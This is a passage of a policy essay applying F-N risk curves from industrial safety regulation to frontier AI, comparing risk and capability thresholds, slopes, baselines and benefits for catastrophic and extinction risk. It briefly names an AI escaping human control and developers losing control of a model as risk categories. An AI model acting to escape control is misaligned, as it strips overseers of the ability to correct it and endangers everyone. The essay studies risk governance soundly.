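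The definition also treats all risks above 50 people alike, so a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of extinction are both "catastrophic" and give a large developer the same duties. The developer must publish a framework describing how it tests whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, but neither duty requires it to state a probability.

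The reporting rules may eventually provide some data on smaller accidents. Developers must tell the authorities if they lose control of a model and even one person is injured. California will publish anonymised summaries of such incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Analysts could use these summaries to start plotting the left-hand end of an F-N curve for AI, though a few years of data on small accidents would be of little help in estimating how often very large ones occur.

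### Limits on risk and limits on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes an early case for putting numbers on acceptable AI risk. It distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, while a capability threshold names something a model can do that would call for extra safeguards, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. An F-N criterion line is a risk threshold, and the paper mentions F-N diagrams as one way to draw such thresholds.

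In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. HSE uses the same word, but the companies could still define their thresholds by capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

They give several reasons to set such limits. A limit on expected deaths can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can see whether it is spending too much on one and too little on the other. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a model to sell, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a regulator who sets a limit on risk can leave developers to find the cheapest way to meet it.

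But they consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable, so they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would choose a tolerable level of risk, model how particular capabilities could lead to deaths, and find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit. Day-to-day decisions would then depend mostly on capability tests, which are easier to carry out.

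Companies have adopted capability thresholds, mostly without the risk limits that were supposed to justify them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that acceptance criteria for frontier AI are "most often operationalised through capability thresholds". They point to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from several research groups on how to set these thresholds better using quantitative risk tiers and harm scenarios. But they find that the current approach mainly captures whether a harm is possible and often neglects outside factors that affect its likelihood.

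In F-N terms, a capability threshold is closer to a vertical cut-off than to a sloping line, because it depends on the size of a possible accident and not on its frequency. It is usually less strict than Hong Kong's cut-off. Some companies treat crossing a threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others add safeguards.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to calling for a frequency. Under the code, developers are expected to estimate risks, but Ziosi and colleagues note that the estimate may be a word such as "moderate" or "critical". The code's example of a quantitative estimate combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Analysts could not plot a word on an F-N chart, and they would first need to convert the euro figures into deaths.

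In aviation, the regulator sets the limit rather than the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a catastrophic failure at most once per billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are also the most legitimate choice to set limits for AI.

### Three events

Suppose a developer estimates that one of its models will cause an incident with 50 or more deaths once in 10,000 years, one with a million or more deaths once in a billion years, and human extinction once in a trillion years. The table shows each estimate divided by the limit from each of the extended British and Dutch lines, so a ratio above 1 fails the criterion.

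| Event | Estimate per year | Slope −1 | Slope −1.5 | Slope −2 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 1 million deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 14 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Extinction | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.83 | 11,000 | 140 million | 69 billion |

This model would pass on a slope of −1 and fail on the steeper ones. The choice between −1 and −2 changes the result only if the estimated frequency falls between the limits those slopes set. The limits are 1 in 100 million and 1 in 2 trillion a year for a million deaths, and about 1 in 830 billion and 1 in 140 billion billion a year for extinction. An estimate above the −1 limit fails on both slopes.

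Now suppose the estimate for extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year. That is about 830 million times the limit at a slope of −1, so arguing about catastrophe aversion by choosing between −1 and −2 would be pointless unless the estimate were too high by at least that factor.

An estimate this high also exceeds the one limit HSE set, which doesn't depend on any slope. The published limit for the frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more people, F(50), is 1 in 5,000 a year. Extinction would be such an accident, so if its frequency is 1 in 1,000 a year, F(50) is at least 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks it absurd to extend a chemical-plant line to 8.3 billion deaths would still have to explain why that limit should not apply to AI.

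People who agree on the slope can still set limits that differ by a factor of 100,000 if they take their anchor points from different industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion. Lines with slope −1 through those two points would allow extinction once in about 8 trillion years and once in about 800,000 trillion years, respectively.

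### The slope implied by a tolerance

The calculation also works backwards. If someone states what yearly chance of extinction she would tolerate, we can join that point to the British anchor and read off the slope. Calling her tolerance T, the slope is

log(T/0.0002) ÷ log(8,300,000,000/50)

In base 10, the second logarithm is 8.22. For a tolerance of 1 in a million, the first logarithm is log 0.005 = −2.30, so the implied slope is −2.30/8.22 = −0.28.

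| Tolerated chance of extinction per year | Implied slope | Expected deaths per year | Number of 50-death accidents that extinction counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | +0.09 | 8.3 million | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1 million | −0.28 | 8,300 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 million | −0.52 | 83 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 830 billion | −1 | 0.01 | 166 million |

The first three tolerances are all more lenient than risk neutrality. A person who accepts HSE's anchor and a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction treats extinction as equivalent to 20,000 accidents that kill 50 people each, or a million deaths in total, even though she might think of herself as very cautious. She gives each death in the extinction about 1/8,300 of the weight she gives a death in an industrial accident.

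At 1 in 1,000, the implied slope is positive, so the line would permit extinction more often than an accident with 50 deaths. The two tolerances contradict each other because every extinction also counts towards F(50), so an activity that caused extinction as often as the line permits would exceed the limit at 50 deaths.

Forecasting a risk is different from tolerating it. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% over the next century, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. She may be appalled by that risk. Putting her forecast into the formula gives a slope of +0.09 again, but this is only the slope a criterion line would need for such a risk to pass, and we can't infer her aversion to catastrophes from it.

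Physicists and people involved in collider policy have stated how much extinction risk they would tolerate from technologies other than AI. The next table applies the same formula to the figure attributed to Compton for the first atomic bomb tests, the "asteroid test" for particle colliders, and Kent's limits. Compton's figure was for a single project, which the table treats as lasting one year.

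| Proposal | Tolerance | Implied slope from the British anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Compton | 3 in 1 million | −0.22 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 1 billion a year | −0.64 |
| Kent, present lives only | 10^−15 a year | −1.37 |
| Kent, including 10^17 future lives | 10^−22 a year | −1.20 |

Kent's two limits look catastrophe averse only because the table connects them to HSE's anchor. Kent used a much stricter anchor and a slope of −1.

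Joining the British anchor to the Dutch limit for 1,000 deaths gives an even more misleading slope of −4.1, although the Dutch line itself has a slope of −2. An implied slope is evidence about aversion only if the same person accepts both points. Otherwise it combines the difference in how strict two people are with how they compare large and small accidents.

The last row also depends on how many deaths extinction counts as. If Kent's limit of 10^−22 applied to 8.3 billion deaths instead of 10^17, the implied slope would be −2.2. A tolerance of 1 in 100 million implies a slope of −0.52 if only present lives count and −0.28 if counting future lives raises the loss to 10^17, because the same tolerance then applies to a much larger loss.

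### Lives that AI might save

The most important reply is that advanced AI might bring greater benefits than a chemical plant, such as cures for diseases. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser limit, and they think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because no other industry is comparable.

Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year that would otherwise be lost one at a time. That is about a sixth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. We can use the N^α weights from earlier to find the yearly extinction risk that would exactly balance this benefit.

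| Slope | Extinction risk balanced by 10 million lives a year |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 830 |
| −1.2 | 1 in 80,000 |
| −1.5 | 1 in 76 million |
| −2 | 1 in 6.9 trillion |

Here the acceptability of a 1 in 1,000 extinction risk does depend on the slope. A regulator who counts lives equally would find the benefits slightly larger than the expected deaths, while one who weights deaths by even N^1.2 would reject the risk because the weighted harm is 80 times the benefits. Both regulators got the same answer from the F-N test because it includes only the harm.

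There are good reasons to look beyond the first row. If extinction also prevents 10^17 future lives, the balancing risk at a slope of −1 falls to 1 in 10 billion. Building AI more slowly may also be the right alternative to compare against. If a year's delay would cause 10 million deaths, a risk-neutral regulator should accept it only if it lowers the total chance of extinction by more than 1 in 830. Many of the people exposed to the risk would also get little of the benefit, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

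HSE lets benefits justify a risk above its upper line only in exceptional circumstances. Someone could argue that curing most diseases would qualify. That would be a reason to set the line aside in this case, but the argument would need evidence that the benefits are real and depend on taking the risk.

The maritime method includes benefits more mechanically, by deriving the line from revenue. For an AI developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, it gives an intolerable line of about 15.6/N if the largest possible death toll is everyone alive. That line would allow extinction once in about 530 million years, and an accident with 50 deaths about once every three years.

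The developer would need revenue of about $27 trillion a year for this method to allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may leave out many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. That objection is fair, but revenue also leaves out many harms.

### Comparison with a baseline risk

Terrorists could try to release a pathogen without help from AI, so a developer can reasonably ask to be held responsible only for the risk its model adds. For risks that AI makes worse, Koessler and colleagues agree that a threshold should usually limit this increase, known as the marginal risk. But they want the limit expressed in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more extra deaths for a common cause such as heart attacks than for a rare one such as shark attacks.

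A small percentage increase in risk can be well over the line in absolute terms. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and a new model raises it by 1%. The increase is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 1,000 times the limit for a million deaths at a slope of −1 and 20 million times the limit at −2.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with baselines including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. If each of 20 successive models raises the chance of an attack by 5% over its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but the chance ends up about 2.7 times as high. When the baseline is competitors' models, each company can call its own contribution small because it expects the others to release something just as dangerous.

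A baseline is less useful for an AI that escapes human control, because Koessler and colleagues class this as a new risk. The developer could still argue that AI lowers the risk of extinction from other causes. Risk managers sometimes accept this kind of trade under a principle that Ziosi and colleagues call "globally at least equivalent", by which a new risk may be acceptable if risk elsewhere has been reduced by at least as much.

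The slope doesn't matter for this trade. Both sides involve the same number of deaths, so the weight N^α cancels and only the probabilities count. If AI adds a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction, preventing every asteroid impact would not make up for it, since Kent put the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids at no more than 1 in 100 million. Preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might make up for it, if the chance that one of these would kill everyone is high enough. But the developer would need credible estimates of both that chance and the risk its AI adds.

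### Estimates too weak for the limits

Analysts would have little information on which to base these estimates. Koessler and colleagues cite the lack of past incidents, poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and the split of information between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. As the previous section showed, a frequency of one in a trillion is hard to establish even in a mature science.

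An invented example applies this to the indirect use of risk thresholds that they recommend. Suppose two groups a year attempt a biological attack that could kill a million people, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The line with slope −1 sets a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, which lets a model raise each group's chance of success by 5 in a billion, or 0.05% of the chance without AI. At a slope of −2, the permitted increase is 0.0000025% of that chance.

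No study comparing people who use the model with people who don't could detect either increase. Both lines therefore lead to the same capability threshold, which is that the model must give would-be attackers no measurable help. A company could adopt that threshold without knowing the slope or the number of groups.

Numerical limits also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, so that no assessor estimates the overall risk. This would help prevent deliberate manipulation, but errors would still compound if the assessors were all too optimistic. If five assessors each underestimate the probability of their stage by half, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value.

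Weak estimates are a better reason to doubt that an AI model passes an F-N test than to doubt that it fails one. Suppose the best estimate of a model's chance of causing extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year. Even if that estimate were 1,000 times too high, the model would still exceed the extinction limit at a slope of −1 by a factor of 830,000. Evidence that a model is safe enough is much harder to get.

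### A line made for one site

HSE wrote its criterion for a "single major industrial activity" whose neighbours are at risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies serve the whole world and their products could cause harm anywhere, so a limit may need to cover harm worldwide.

A defender of AI could argue that an activity affecting everyone deserves a larger allowance than one chemical plant. Maritime regulators similarly scaled their limits to the number of passengers. If HSE's line suits a site with 10,000 people within reach, scaling it to 8.3 billion people multiplies k by 830,000, and the line becomes 8,300/N. Extinction (N = 8.3 billion) would then be allowed once in a million years. This is probably the strongest argument for that tolerance, and it keeps the slope at −1.

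But the same line would allow 166 accidents a year with 50 or more deaths, or about one every two days. Few people who would accept a 1 in a million chance of extinction would also accept that many AI disasters. If they want a limit near HSE's for the smaller accidents, the implied slope is again −0.28.

The regulator must also decide whether one model, one developer or the whole industry counts as a single activity. The US space industry faced a similar question on a smaller scale. It used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure during a launch, but later replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, close to their sum. A regulator could likewise set one limit for all AI developers, though new developers would then need a share of existing developers' allowance.

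Yearly frequencies also fit AI poorly. They suit a plant that runs much the same way for decades, but the danger from AI may be concentrated in the few years when developers first build systems they can't reliably control. Suppose someone would tolerate a 1 in a million total chance of extinction, all of it within five years. Averaged over those five years, that is 1 in 5 million a year and implies a slope of −0.36, but averaged over a century, it is 1 in 100 million a year and implies a slope of −0.52. The second slope looks stricter, although the total chance of extinction is the same.
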